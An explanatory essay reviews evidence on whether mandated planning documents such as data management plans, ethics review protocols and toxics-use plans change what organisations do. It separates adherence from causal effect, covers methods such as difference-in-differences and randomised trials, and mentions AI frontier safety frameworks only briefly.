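# Do mandated planning documents change behaviour? The evidence, and what it means for AI safety frameworks

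## What are mandated planning documents, and what would count as an effect?

A mandated planning document is a written statement of how its author will handle a risk or a duty, which a regulator, funder or law requires the author to produce before acting. Such documents are common in research, environmental protection, finance and industrial safety. For example, a biologist applying for a grant explains where she will deposit her data, and a meat packer lists the points on the production line where bacteria could get in. The people who will do the work write the plan, whereas under most other regulation the government itself sets the method or the result.

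When firms must write the planning documents themselves, scholars call the approach management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. A technology standard prescribes equipment or procedures, and a performance standard limits outputs. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to analyse its own risks and write its own plan, without specifying the method or the result.

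The main kinds of mandated planning document differ in who reads them and in what happens if one is poor or ignored. Researchers write data management plans for their funding agencies, and grant reviewers read them. A weak plan can delay an award, and a funder may count failure to follow the plan against the researcher's next application. Scientists who want to study people write a protocol for an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve it before the research begins and can suspend a study that departs from it. A US federal agency that plans to build or license a large project writes an environmental impact statement (EIS), which predicts the project's environmental effects and compares alternatives. The public comments on the statement, and a court can stop the project until the agency fixes a defective one, but it cannot make the agency choose the least harmful option.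 Many countries copied this procedure, called environmental impact assessment, which is why Cashmore et al. (2004) call the US law behind it one of the most influential policy innovations of the twentieth century.

Each company listed on a US exchange writes a risk factor disclosure, the section of its annual report that lists the main risks to the business. Investors and the securities regulator read these disclosures, and a misleading one can lead to a lawsuit. Food processors, chemical plants and heavy users of toxic substances write safety and pollution plans, which inspectors may check and, under some laws, enforce. The newest kind of document is the frontier safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models.

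Risk factor disclosure fits the definition least well, since a company can name a danger without committing to do anything about it. Coglianese and Lazer would classify a disclosure rule by its purpose. They treat disclosure as the goal if the rule is meant to inform the public, but count the rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation if it is meant to make managers more aware of how their firm affects society.

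### How a document could change conduct

A plan changes what happens in a laboratory or on a factory floor only if somebody acts differently because of it. This could happen in five ways.

An organisation may learn something by writing a plan. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm deciding whether to study its own processes. Suppose the firm sees a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million, and otherwise expects to find nothing useful. The study is worth $100,000 in expectation, so if it costs $150,000, the firm will not do it. If a rule requires such firms to plan anyway, nine in ten lose their $150,000, but the tenth finds the million-dollar change and makes it voluntarily, because the change is profitable once the study is done. Massachusetts built its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 on this theory. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace those chemicals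 through the plant and draw up a plan for using less, but they do not have to carry it out.

A reviewer may refuse the draft, as IRBs routinely do. Practice varies in food safety. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canadian regulators had to approve a fish processor's plan before the plant could use it, while US regulators looked at the plan when they came to inspect. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference largely to money. They also think early review makes it harder for a firm to treat planning as a "paper exercise". But the reviewer has to be able to judge the plan. US meat inspectors were in the plants continuously and could check whether staff followed a plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to assess its quality.

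Publishing a document can give outsiders something to use against a firm. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, report that after Congress made firms publicly disclose their releases of toxic substances, some managers were shocked to find their company at or near the top of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) list of polluters. They responded with targets, training and closer monitoring. Those disclosures contained release figures and no plans, so the example applies only to planning documents that are about as specific. Outsiders can't use the Massachusetts toxics plans in this way, because the state treats them as proprietary and does not release them.

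The text may also become enforceable. EPA and state inspectors can arrive unannounced at a chemical plant and check whether the firm has followed its own accident-prevention plan. This looks like the most dependable of the five routes, but it can discourage useful analysis. Coglianese and Lazer add to their imaginary firm's study a 10% chance of uncovering a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will then force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of the study falls from plus $100,000 to minus $100,000. The firm will now avoid planning if it can, even though it would have planned without any regulation. If it has to plan, it has a reason to look less hard or keep what it finds to itself. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators who require firms to carry out their plans also need to impose at least some requirements on the planning itself,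 so that they can see how firms reached their conclusions.

Finally, a mandate can change behaviour through the person who writes the plan. A rule that demands a competent plan every year or two creates work for someone who understands the subject, and that person acquires a budget, a reason to ask colleagues for data and perhaps some standing when decisions come up. According to Coglianese and Nash, a firm's environmental impact depends partly on which kinds of professionals managers include in key meetings. Massachusetts goes some way towards ensuring that firms involve such a person by requiring a state-authorised planner to certify each toxics plan. This route is the hardest to observe from outside, since it need not leave any trace in the document, and it is easy to imagine where it does not exist. Coglianese and Nash warn researchers against confusing managers' commitment with the practices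 that committed managers adopt. If the commitment is what changes a firm's behaviour, forcing the practices on an indifferent firm will achieve little.

Compliance theatre is the case in which none of the five routes operates, so the author produces the required document but behaves as it would have without the rule. Some of it is surely done in bad faith, but the definition doesn't require that. Coglianese and Lazer expect some firms to spend as little as possible on analysis, and to see little good in writing down hazards that an inspector would be unlikely to spot, especially expensive ones. A laboratory that has always shared its data, and now writes two honest pages promising to continue, fits the definition as well as a firm that copies its plan from a template. Sociologists and lawyers have theories about why organisations so often settle for symbolic compliance, but the definition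 here concerns only what people do.

### Adherence and effect

Adherence is the share of a plan's commitments that were carried out. Effect is the difference between what people did under the rule and what they would have done without it. Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, define the effect of public programmes generally in the same way. People who ask whether plans "work" often mean adherence but quote figures for effect, or the reverse.

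Suppose that 40 of 100 laboratories would share their data without being asked. Rule A requires every laboratory to submit a plan promising to share. All 100 promise, and 60 share. Rule B also requires a plan, but the plan may say that the laboratory will not share. Only the 40 willing laboratories promise to share, and all 40 do.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Would share without any rule | 40 | 40 |
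| Promise to share | 100 | 40 |
| Share | 60 | 40 |
| Adherence | 60% | 100% |
| Effect | +20 laboratories | 0 |

An auditor would find 40 broken promises under Rule A and none under Rule B, even though Rule A led 20 more laboratories to make their data public and Rule B changed only the amount of paperwork.

Adherence alone barely narrows down the effect. If we know only that all 100 laboratories promised to share and 60 did, the number that would have shared anyway could be anything from 0 to 100, so the effect could be anything from plus 60 to minus 40. An effect can be negative if, for example, a firm gives up planning because it fears what the regulator will make of its findings. Low adherence is not a reliable sign of ambition either. If only 40 laboratories had shared under Rule A, adherence would have been 40% and the effect zero. The effect is also a net figure, so plus 20 could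 mean that 25 laboratories started sharing and 5 stopped.

International law has close parallels to Rule B, and scholars have argued about this problem for decades. The clearest example in Raustiala's *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) is whaling. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, the total quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance was nearly perfect but the treaties caused very little of it. (Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so actual compliance was lower than reported.) *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out a similar problem with the Kyoto Protocol, which measured cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia had therefore already made huge reductions when it signed up.

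There is reason to expect more cases like these, though they could be oddities. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted their colleagues' finding that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, but objected to the inference that enforcement therefore matters little. They argued that states tend to write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. This applies at least as strongly to a planning document, because its author decides what to promise. High adherence may therefore reflect a well-run organisation, or one that was careful to promise little more than it would have done anyway.

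The Massachusetts toxics law shows how the confusion arises. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning. That is an impressive figure for a law that does not require facilities to carry out their projects. But it is a self-reported measure of adherence, and a single project was enough to count. It does not show how many of those projects the facilities would have undertaken anyway.

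### How researchers can detect an effect

To measure a rule's effect directly, a researcher would have to impose the rule, record what people did, then go back in time and record what they did without it. Bennear and Coglianese use this thought experiment to explain what every real method tries to approximate. The methods differ in what they use to estimate how people would have behaved without the rule.

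The simplest stand-in for what would have happened without a rule is what happened before it. A before-and-after study therefore attributes any change in conduct after the rule to the rule itself. Massachusetts did roughly this when it claimed that its toxics law was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87% fall in emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that toxic emissions also fell by more than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable planning law. Something else in the region or its industries was also reducing emissions, and a before-and-after comparison attributes that reduction to the law too.

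A difference-in-differences study deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group that the rule did not touch:

effect = (change in the covered group) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose a funder of chemistry starts requiring data management plans, and the proportion of chemistry laboratories that share their data rises from 30% to 55%. Over the same years, the proportion among physics laboratories, which face no such rule, rises from 20% to 40%. A before-and-after study of chemistry would report an effect of 25 percentage points, but subtracting the 20-point rise in physics leaves 5. The two fields can start at different levels, but this estimate is right only if chemistry would also have risen by 20 points without the rule. No one can verify that, because no one can observe what chemistry laboratories would have done without it. If a new chemistry database opened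 in the same year as the rule, for example, the database may have caused the 5-point difference.

Researchers can also try to make the groups more alike, by matching each covered firm to an uncovered one of similar size and age, or by holding such differences constant statistically. Bennear and Coglianese illustrate how much this can matter with a study of clean-air rules by the economist Michael Greenstone. Sulphur dioxide fell faster in US counties under stricter regulation than in other counties. But once Greenstone accounted for other differences between the counties, the stricter regulation explained only a small part of the fall, generally too small to distinguish from chance. Neither method accounts for differences that nobody has recorded, such as how much a plant's manager cares.

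Laws that apply in only some places are therefore useful to researchers. By Coglianese and Nash's count, 14 US states had planning laws resembling the Massachusetts one by 2006, and the other states had none. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) uses this difference between states to evaluate the programmes.

A randomised trial gives the most trustworthy answer. If a funder chose by lot which applicants had to write a plan, the two groups would differ systematically only in the plan, so the funder could estimate its effect by comparing what they did. Bennear and Coglianese found such trials rare, if not entirely absent, in environmental policy. Officials decide whom to regulate based on size or pollution, which also affect results. An agency that cannot assign a voluntary programme by lot could still invite a random selection of firms, and a researcher could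 use the random invitations to estimate the programme's effect on firms that joined because they were invited.

Most researchers who study planning documents use none of these designs. They grade the documents or check adherence, mostly for practical reasons. A mandate produces plans that a researcher can score against a checklist without visiting anybody, but it produces none from the people it doesn't cover. Bennear and Coglianese describe the same problem with pollution records: firms report their emissions because regulation requires it, so the data start when the regulation does and cover only regulated firms. Many mandates also apply to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group.

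US federal agencies must prepare a regulatory impact analysis, an advance estimate of costs and benefits, for every major regulation. Two decades after the requirement took its modern form, *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) reported that few people had examined the quality of these documents or how officials used them. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, later assessed both in its Regulatory Report Card, which covered 2008 to 2013. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig, 2016) summarises the results, including the finding that agencies often adopted expensive rules without knowing whether they would solve a significant problem. This finding reflects badly on the analyses, but it doesn't show whether agencies would have regulated better, worse or the same without having to write them.

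Research on ethics review has the same gap. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) observes that published studies cover topics such as the boards' composition, staffing, review times and consistency, but that none measures whether the boards protect the welfare and rights of research participants. More studies of the same type would not fill this gap, however careful they were. The article recommends randomised trials, or prospective studies that follow groups of participants over time.

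A planning mandate's effect on harm is hardest to measure where the harm is rare, which is where these mandates are concentrated. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation suits problems where government cannot readily measure the outcome and where firms are too varied for one technical fix. A regulator that could easily measure the harm would set a limit on it instead of requiring a plan. So where a planning rule is most suitable, researchers also lack the outcome data they need to evaluate it.

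When serious accidents are rare, a plan's effect on them is hard to detect. Suppose one chemical plant in 1,000 has a serious accident in a given year, and a good plan would halve that risk, which would be a large effect for a safety policy. A researcher compares 1,000 plants that have plans with 1,000 that do not. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the researcher needs to see nearly 50 accidents in the group without plans, which would take nearly 50 years. A larger sample would help, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a rule on chemical accidents that covers more than 25,000 facilities. But the rule applies to all of them, and the facilities outside it mostly hold too little of the dangerous chemicals to make a fair comparison. A single firm's clean record is even weaker evidence, because ten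 years without an accident are statistically compatible with a yearly risk as high as one in four.

Researchers therefore measure more frequent events, such as near misses, lapses in routine or insurance claims, and hope that these rise and fall with the disasters they care about. The missing comparison is a problem for these measures too. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, and cautiously suggest that accident-prevention planning may have helped. But OSHA adopted its planning rule in 1992 and the EPA followed in 1996, so no federal rule required plants to write these plans during the first half of that decade.

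## Do data management plans lead researchers to share their data?

Data sharing is much easier to observe than a chemical accident. If a researcher promised to put a dataset in a public archive, anyone can check a few years later whether it is there. Data management plans should therefore be among the easier planning documents to evaluate.

In a typical data management plan, a researcher describes the data the project will produce, the documentation others will need to understand them (called metadata), where others can get them, and any reason for withholding some. Smale, Unsworth and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of the History, Advocacy and Efficacy of Data Management Plans*, trace the first plans to 1966, when engineers on complex aeronautical projects wrote them for use within their own teams. Funders adopted the idea in the 2000s because they wanted other scientists to reuse the data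 they had paid for. The UK's Medical Research Council began requiring plans in 2006 and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, in 2007. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in January 2011 with a rule that covers every proposal, even for projects that will produce no data. According to Smale and colleagues, the reports that urged funders to require plans rested at best on workshops and interviews, and offered no quantitative evidence that plans would work.

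The European Commission asked all applicants to the main parts of its Horizon 2020 research programme for a short outline of how they would manage their data. It also asked projects in a data-sharing pilot, which covered about a fifth of the programme, for a fuller plan within six months. In 2003, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring applicants for large grants to address data sharing. In January 2023, it extended the requirement to nearly all the research it funds that generates scientific data.

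### Who checks the plans

NIH programme staff assess each plan. Under the policy NIH (2020) adopted, outside peer reviewers may comment on the budget for data sharing, but their comments do not affect the application's score. NIH expects applicants to maximise "appropriate" sharing and to explain any ethical, legal or technical limits. It decided against a uniform requirement to share all data, but it holds researchers to the plan it has approved. In *What happens if I do not comply with the NIH policy*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, Goldman quotes the sanctions: NIH can add special conditions to a grant, terminate it, or count non-compliance against the researcher's future applications.

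There is little sign that funders have used such powers. *Compliance Culture or Culture Change?* (Neylon, 2017) reviewed funders' policies around the world and found no explicit report of a sanction, and essentially no information on how many researchers complied. *Federal Research* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered 19 agencies that fund research. It found that 16 of them required plans, but 11 had not fully developed or implemented ways to make sure that researchers complied with their rules on public access. Officials blamed a lack of resources and the difficulty of tracking compliance.

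Reviewers do not seem to have rewarded good plans either. Smale and colleagues cite a study of NSF applications from the University of Illinois, in which funded and unfunded applicants had proposed much the same data sharing.

NIH has made its plans shorter and easier to check. Its staff had evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found most of them acceptable, either at once or after minor revisions, but many were too long and full of irrelevant detail. NIH (2026) therefore replaced the prose with a form of mostly yes-or-no questions, which applicants have had to use since 25 May 2026. Applicants state whether they will share as much of their data as is appropriate, whether they will do so by the time they publish, and whether the data will stay available for as long as the archive or journal requires. Anyone who answers "no" has up to 300 words to explain why. A short table lists the expected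 types of data and the archives that might hold them. A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026), moves existing grants to the new form. Since 1 October 2026, researchers have not needed permission to change an approved plan. They report any changes, and what they have done to share their data, in their annual progress report.

These changes could work against each other. An official can check a "yes" against an archive far more easily than several paragraphs of prose, and researchers have to return to the subject every year in the annual report. But ticking three boxes doesn't require researchers to think much about how to share their data, so they lose much of what they might have learned by writing a plan. Researchers who can revise their plans without permission can also change their promises to match what they have already done, which would raise adherence without making any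 more data public.

### What researchers promise

*Using Data Management Plans to Explore Variability in Research Data Management Practices* (Parham, Carlson and colleagues, 2016) is the largest multi-university study of what NSF applicants wrote in their plans. Parham and colleagues scored 500 plans from successful applications, 100 from each of five US universities, and analysed the 465 for projects expected to produce data. Researchers ruled out sharing their data in only 2.6% of these plans. But only half of the plans fully described how the data would become public, while 41% did so incompletely and 9% did not address it. About 85% named no metadata standard, although some fields have none.

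The promises varied widely by discipline. Three-quarters of the biologists' plans named a data centre or archive, compared with 8.5% of the engineers'. Engineers preferred to publish data in journals (45%) or send them on request (38%), and computer scientists most often chose a personal website (44%). All of these researchers wrote plans for the same funder, so the plans probably reflected each field's habits more than they changed them. Neylon's review supports this interpretation, since it reports that sharing is strongest in fields such as genomics, where specialised archives often date from the 1980s and 1990s, well before funders began to require plans.

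At an Australian university that requires a plan for every research project, Smale and colleagues found much worse plans. They gave each of 813 plans a score out of five for its information on digital data storage, with a point for each basic fact, such as the location of the server or how long the data would be kept, and 88% scored zero. The reviewers judged that 49% of the plans showed poor effort, and thought that an outsider could find all the data using the plan in only 3% of cases. Smale and colleagues add from their own experience that academics paste in whole grant applications, overuse jargon or write "perfunctory and provocative assertions". They do not claim that this university is typical. In a much smaller study of 21 funded projects, Pham, Moulaison-Sandy and colleagues judged 18 of the plans adequate.

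Staff at KU Leuven in Belgium have reviewed more than 2,600 plans, and *Data Management Plans*, an account of the scheme, reports that the reviews significantly improved them. In *Untapped Potential*, Carlson (2023) analysed plans at the University of Michigan and saw promise in them as a way for researchers to tell university staff what help they will need, though he also found barriers to this. Neither finding shows that more data became public. Parham and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the studies of plans' content, which is that researchers write proposals to win money and so may describe what the funder wants to hear.

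### What researchers did afterwards

Few studies have checked plans against the data researchers actually shared. The most informative is *Water, Water, Everywhere*, by two librarians (Van Tuyl and Whitmire, 2016). They identified 91 NSF projects at Oregon State University that began after the 2011 rule and had ended by July 2015, and obtained the plans for 33 of them. Eight of these were for workshops, equipment and the like, leaving 25 that should have produced data. For each one, the librarians looked where the plan said the data would be, then on the NSF's page for the grant, on the researchers' websites and in a general index of datasets. They awarded up to two points on each of four criteria: whether a stranger could find the data, get access to them, understand them, and use them without much reformatting.

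Nineteen of the 25 projects (76%) scored zero out of eight. Four scored six or more, and three of those had used a public archive. Ten plans had promised to put data on a website, but the librarians found data there for only two of them.

Van Tuyl and Whitmire did not look at any projects without plans, so they could not tell how many of the 24% with findable data would have shared it anyway. Their evidence therefore does not establish their conclusion that writing a plan has "very little bearing" on whether researchers share. The NSF had expected its researchers to share data since at least 1995, so the main change in 2011 was the requirement to write a plan. Searching for data from Oregon State projects that ended just before that change would have provided a rough comparison.

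The 76% also doesn't quite measure how often researchers broke their promises. Four plans offered data only on request and four offered them through conference presentations, and a researcher could keep either promise without putting data where a librarian could find them. Some projects had finished so recently that their data were not yet due. The sample is also small. Even if these 25 projects were a random draw, the true share of projects with findable data could be from about 9% to 45%. Still, most of these researchers had told a funder that they would share, and a determined search found no data from three-quarters of the projects.

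*From Intentions to Practice* (2026), a Tampere University study of the Finnish university's own researchers, compares the plans they sent to the Research Council of Finland in 2021 and 2022 with a follow-up survey on what they did and why it differed from their plans. The team concluded that planning tools need to make sharing easier to track and verify. A survey can uncover reasons that a search of archives would miss, but it relies on researchers to report their own lapses. Like the Oregon study, this one measures how closely researchers followed their plans and has no comparison group that wrote none.

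A partial comparison comes from a funder that requires researchers to actually share their data. The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council manages the public damages that Exxon paid after its tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and requires the scientists it funds to make their data public within a year of collecting them. In *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing*, Couture, Blake and colleagues (2018) analysed a four-person team's attempt to recover data from 315 of these projects between 2012 and 2014. The team tracked down the scientists and offered to format the data, but obtained data from only 81 projects (26%).

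The council formalised its policy only in 1994, so Couture and colleagues could compare projects before and after. The recovery rate for the later projects was 24%, and the formal policy was associated with a lower chance of recovery even after they accounted for field, type of institution and the age of the data. They suspect that other factors explain the drop, but there is no sign that writing the requirement down helped. The result is close to Oregon State's 24%, but one team searched public sources and the other requested data by email and telephone, so the similarity is weak evidence about what plans add to a bare requirement.

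Only four of the Alaskan scientists refused outright to share their data. In half of the cases where the team failed to get the data, the scientist replied at first and then stopped, and in another 35% the team never made contact. This is the best argument for planning ahead, because nobody has to trace a scientist 15 years later if the data went into an archive during the project.

Many journals now ask authors to state in each paper whether and how readers can get the data, and these statements have a poor record too. Gabelica and colleagues requested data from authors who had offered to share them. Only 14% responded and about 7% supplied usable data, according to The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022). The study tested statements in published papers rather than funders' plans, but it is a reason to doubt any plan that offers data "on request". Some authors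 explained that they had never obtained consent to share, or had misplaced the files, and earlier planning might have prevented both problems.

Smale and colleagues searched the literature and informally asked data specialists for systematic evidence that completing a plan benefits researchers, universities or funders. They found none, partly because hardly anyone had tested it. The studies above do not provide that evidence either, because none compares similar researchers with and without a plan.

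### Whether it matters how funders ask

Neylon's *Building a Culture of Data Sharing* describes a pilot with seven projects funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre, ranging from a Brazilian plant database to an Egyptian campaign against harassment. Each project listed its data at a workshop, wrote a plan with some support and reported back later. Neylon concludes that the usual kind of plan, which a funder demands at application and never uses again, is "at best neutral and likely counter productive". He argues that researchers learn to treat data management as a formality when a plan is required only once, and that repeated contact shows them the funder cares about it.

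The pilot supports part of this. Most participants found the planning process useful, and the less experienced groups reported better backups and archiving. But participants had little further use for the plan once they had written it. They found a simple inventory of their data more helpful, and three groups said that a plan at the application stage would have been no use because they did not yet know what data they would have. Neylon also found that the funder's programme officers, who were supposed to advise grantees and monitor compliance, often lacked the time and expertise to do so.

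The claim of harm has weaker support. All seven projects were already under way and received help, so the pilot did not include the practice Neylon criticises. It also ended before most of them had shared their data. "At best neutral" is a reasonable inference from what the participants said about their plans, but the pilot did not measure a decline in anyone's willingness to share.

The best evidence that a funder's approach can matter comes from the UK. Montague-Hellen (2023), in *Publishers, funders and institutions*, analysed 3,277 papers from four research universities, published between January 2021 and February 2022. Some were funded by the seven research councils that make up UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Among papers with a data statement, the odds of a direct link to the data or to a record describing them were 4.23 times as high for papers funded by the Natural Environment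 Research Council as for papers without UKRI money, and 3.45 times as high for those funded by the Economic and Social Research Council. (If 20% of the comparison papers had a link, odds 4.23 times as high would mean about 51%.) Both councils tell researchers which archives to use, and the environmental council also helps them deposit their data. UKRI had neither rewards nor sanctions for sharing, so if the instructions caused the difference, they did so without enforcement.

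There is a similar contrast among journals. Frontiers, which requires a data statement, almost always got one, but it accepted "available on request". Its statements were more likely than those in Elsevier's journals to use that phrase, and less likely to include a direct link to the data. The Royal Society of Chemistry gives authors a list of archives and requires them to deposit their data, and the odds that its papers included a direct link were more than eight times the odds for Elsevier's.

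Differences between fields could explain much of this. Montague-Hellen did not match the papers by subject, and environmental scientists may have shared more regardless of what their funder told them. The social science figure also makes that council look better than it should, because its researchers were fairly unlikely to include a data statement at all.

Requiring a plan does not explain the differences between the councils. In 2017 six of the seven required one. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council did not. It made universities responsible for storing data and making them available, and could threaten a whole university's funding. Compared with papers without UKRI funding, its papers had 1.83 times the odds of a direct link, almost the same as the 1.90 for the biology council, which did require plans. The Medical Research Council had required plans for longest, but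 its papers were not significantly more likely to have a link than papers without UKRI funding.

Funders can also judge applicants on their record of sharing data. The Australian Antarctic Science programme does this, and Smale and colleagues cite evidence that its researchers' data management improved as a result.

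## Does ethics review of study protocols change how research is done?

An institutional review board (IRB) can stop a study, whereas a weak data management plan rarely does. *Sec. 46.109 IRB review of research*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a board approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. For research on drugs, medical devices and other products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, in the eCFR, lets officials at a university or hospital reject a study that the board has approved, but not approve one that the board has not approved.

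### From protocol to annual review

Congress set up the system in 1974, two years after a news report exposed the Tuskegee study. The US Public Health Service had been recording the course of syphilis in African American men since 1932 and had not offered them penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) describes how review works now. The researcher sends the board a protocol, which explains how the study will run, and related documents such as the consent form. The board has at least five members, who ask whether the study minimises risks, selects participants fairly and tells people enough to decide whether to take part. If the risks exceed those of daily life or a routine medical examination, a majority of the board must meet to discuss the study, with at least one non-scientist present. One experienced member can review many lower-risk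 studies alone, and some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt.

Once the board approves a study, researchers can enrol participants, but the board continues to oversee it. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Ethics From the Inside*, researchers normally need approval before they change a protocol, and must report "adverse events", such as an illness that the study may have caused. The board can respond by demanding revisions or by suspending or ending the research.

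Kusterbeck (2025), in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, gives examples from board members. One board postponed a decision on a study that would mount cameras on cribs to investigate sudden infant death, because it wanted legal and privacy experts to advise on questions such as whether courts could use the recordings in child abuse cases. Another questioned a trial of a drug for shoulder pain after surgery, because earlier studies had found that the drug made no significant difference, and delayed its vote so that the researcher could revise the protocol. In a third case, a board opposed a study after a member argued that it looked less like research than a way for the institution to make money. These are members' anecdotes, but in each case the researchers could not simply go ahead.

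### What boards miss

The veto is of little use if the board overlooks the problem. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions, as summarised in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and requested changes to it in 88% of cases. But among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce the risk, and half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Members may have skipped some of these points because the protocol already handled them well. Still, the panels spent much of their effort on the wording of the consent form.

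Boards can also approve flawed consent forms. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 US sites took part in a trial of oxygen levels for premature infants. Infants given less oxygen died at a significantly higher rate. Federal officials later decided that the consent form approved by the lead university's board did not describe that foreseeable risk. They then suspended their enforcement action while they developed guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means.

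Boards pay uneven attention to scientific quality. Kusterbeck describes a study of the written procedures and other materials of 36 boards, only 10% of which mentioned controlling for confounders, meaning other differences between groups that could explain a result. This is an ethical gap as well as a scientific one, because a badly designed trial exposes people to risk without teaching anyone anything. In 2009, GAO investigators tested three independent boards, which are not part of any institution that conducts or sponsors research. The investigators submitted a protocol for a medical device that did not exist, and one board approved it.

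Regulators rarely inspect the boards themselves. The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which covers research funded by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversee about 2,300 of them. GAO found that the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and OHRP about seven. The most common failings cited in the FDA's warning and restriction letters concerned minutes and written procedures. The former head of OHRP's compliance division estimated that a single case took 60–70% of her team's time, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. In that case, a participant in a depression study had died by suicide, and OHRP found wider failures in how the New York State Psychiatric Institute reviewed research.

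### The missing evidence on protection

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 empirical studies of US institutional review boards, none of which measured whether the boards were effective at protecting participants. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) covered 198 papers from a wider literature. Of these, 74% examined administrative processes, and only seven papers examined participants.

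GAO reported in 2023 that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well boards protect people, although official bodies had been recommending some such evaluation since the late 1990s. It asked HHS to bring experts together to find a way. The resulting webinar, which OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) records, considered four kinds of measure:

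- **Monitoring after approval.** Staff check whether researchers and boards follow the rules and the approved protocol. Penn State runs such audits, and its representative thought they could probably help if universities paid for them. In the terms used here, they measure adherence.
- **Accreditation and peer review.** Outside professionals examine a board's procedures and watch it work. In a survey of accredited organisations, 73% of respondents thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants, but only 41% of the administrators replied, and all of them worked for organisations that had chosen to seek accreditation.
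- **Participants' experiences.** Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at a commercial review company, objected that people can come to harm after an excellent review and escape it after a terrible one. Participants also can't easily tell whether the board or the researchers caused a problem.
- **The quality of deliberation.** The sociologist Laura Stark, who observed three boards at work, argued that disagreement between boards is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Each may be deciding consistently with its own past cases.

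The first, second and fourth of these could help a university find a careless board, but a board could do well on all three without making any study safer. Measuring participants' experiences comes closest to measuring protection. Gelinas's objection is strong against judging one board by what happened in a few studies, but chance matters less across thousands of participants, and a randomised comparison would spread its effects evenly between the groups. This strengthens the case for the trials David Resnik recommended in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*.

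The law requires ethics review for most of the research that matters, so researchers can't measure its effect by randomly assigning risky drug trials to go without it. They could more easily randomise how much review a study gets, for example by auditing some studies after approval and not others. That would show whether additional oversight helps, but not what ethics boards achieve overall. APS Observer's *The IRB Review System* proposed comparing the rate of harmful incidents from decade to decade. This would at least count harm instead of the problems that boards find in protocols, but changes in medicine, law and professional norms over the same decades could also have affected the rate.

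Official progress has been slow. HHS's advisory committee on human research, SACHRP (2023), recommended more inspections, training and peer review in the short term, but admitted that these were proxies for effectiveness. HHS terminated the committee in March 2025. GAO lists all four of its 2023 recommendations as open, although it credits the agencies with partial progress on two, including the one on measuring effectiveness.

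### Do researchers keep to the approved plan?

Ethics committees keep protocols on file, so what researchers planned can be compared with what they published. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) made this comparison for 102 trials that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995. A trial's primary outcome is the measurement that researchers choose in advance as the main test of the treatment. In 62% of the trials, researchers changed, dropped or added at least one primary outcome in the published articles. For results on how well treatments worked, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high when the result was statistically significant as when it was not.

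Changing outcomes matters because it makes false positives more likely. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Researchers who can choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results will therefore often have a significant one to report.

This is poor adherence, but to a part of the protocol that committees had little reason to enforce. They approve what researchers will do to participants and do not normally compare the published article with the protocol. The Danish study does not show that researchers gave higher doses than they had promised or skipped the consent form.

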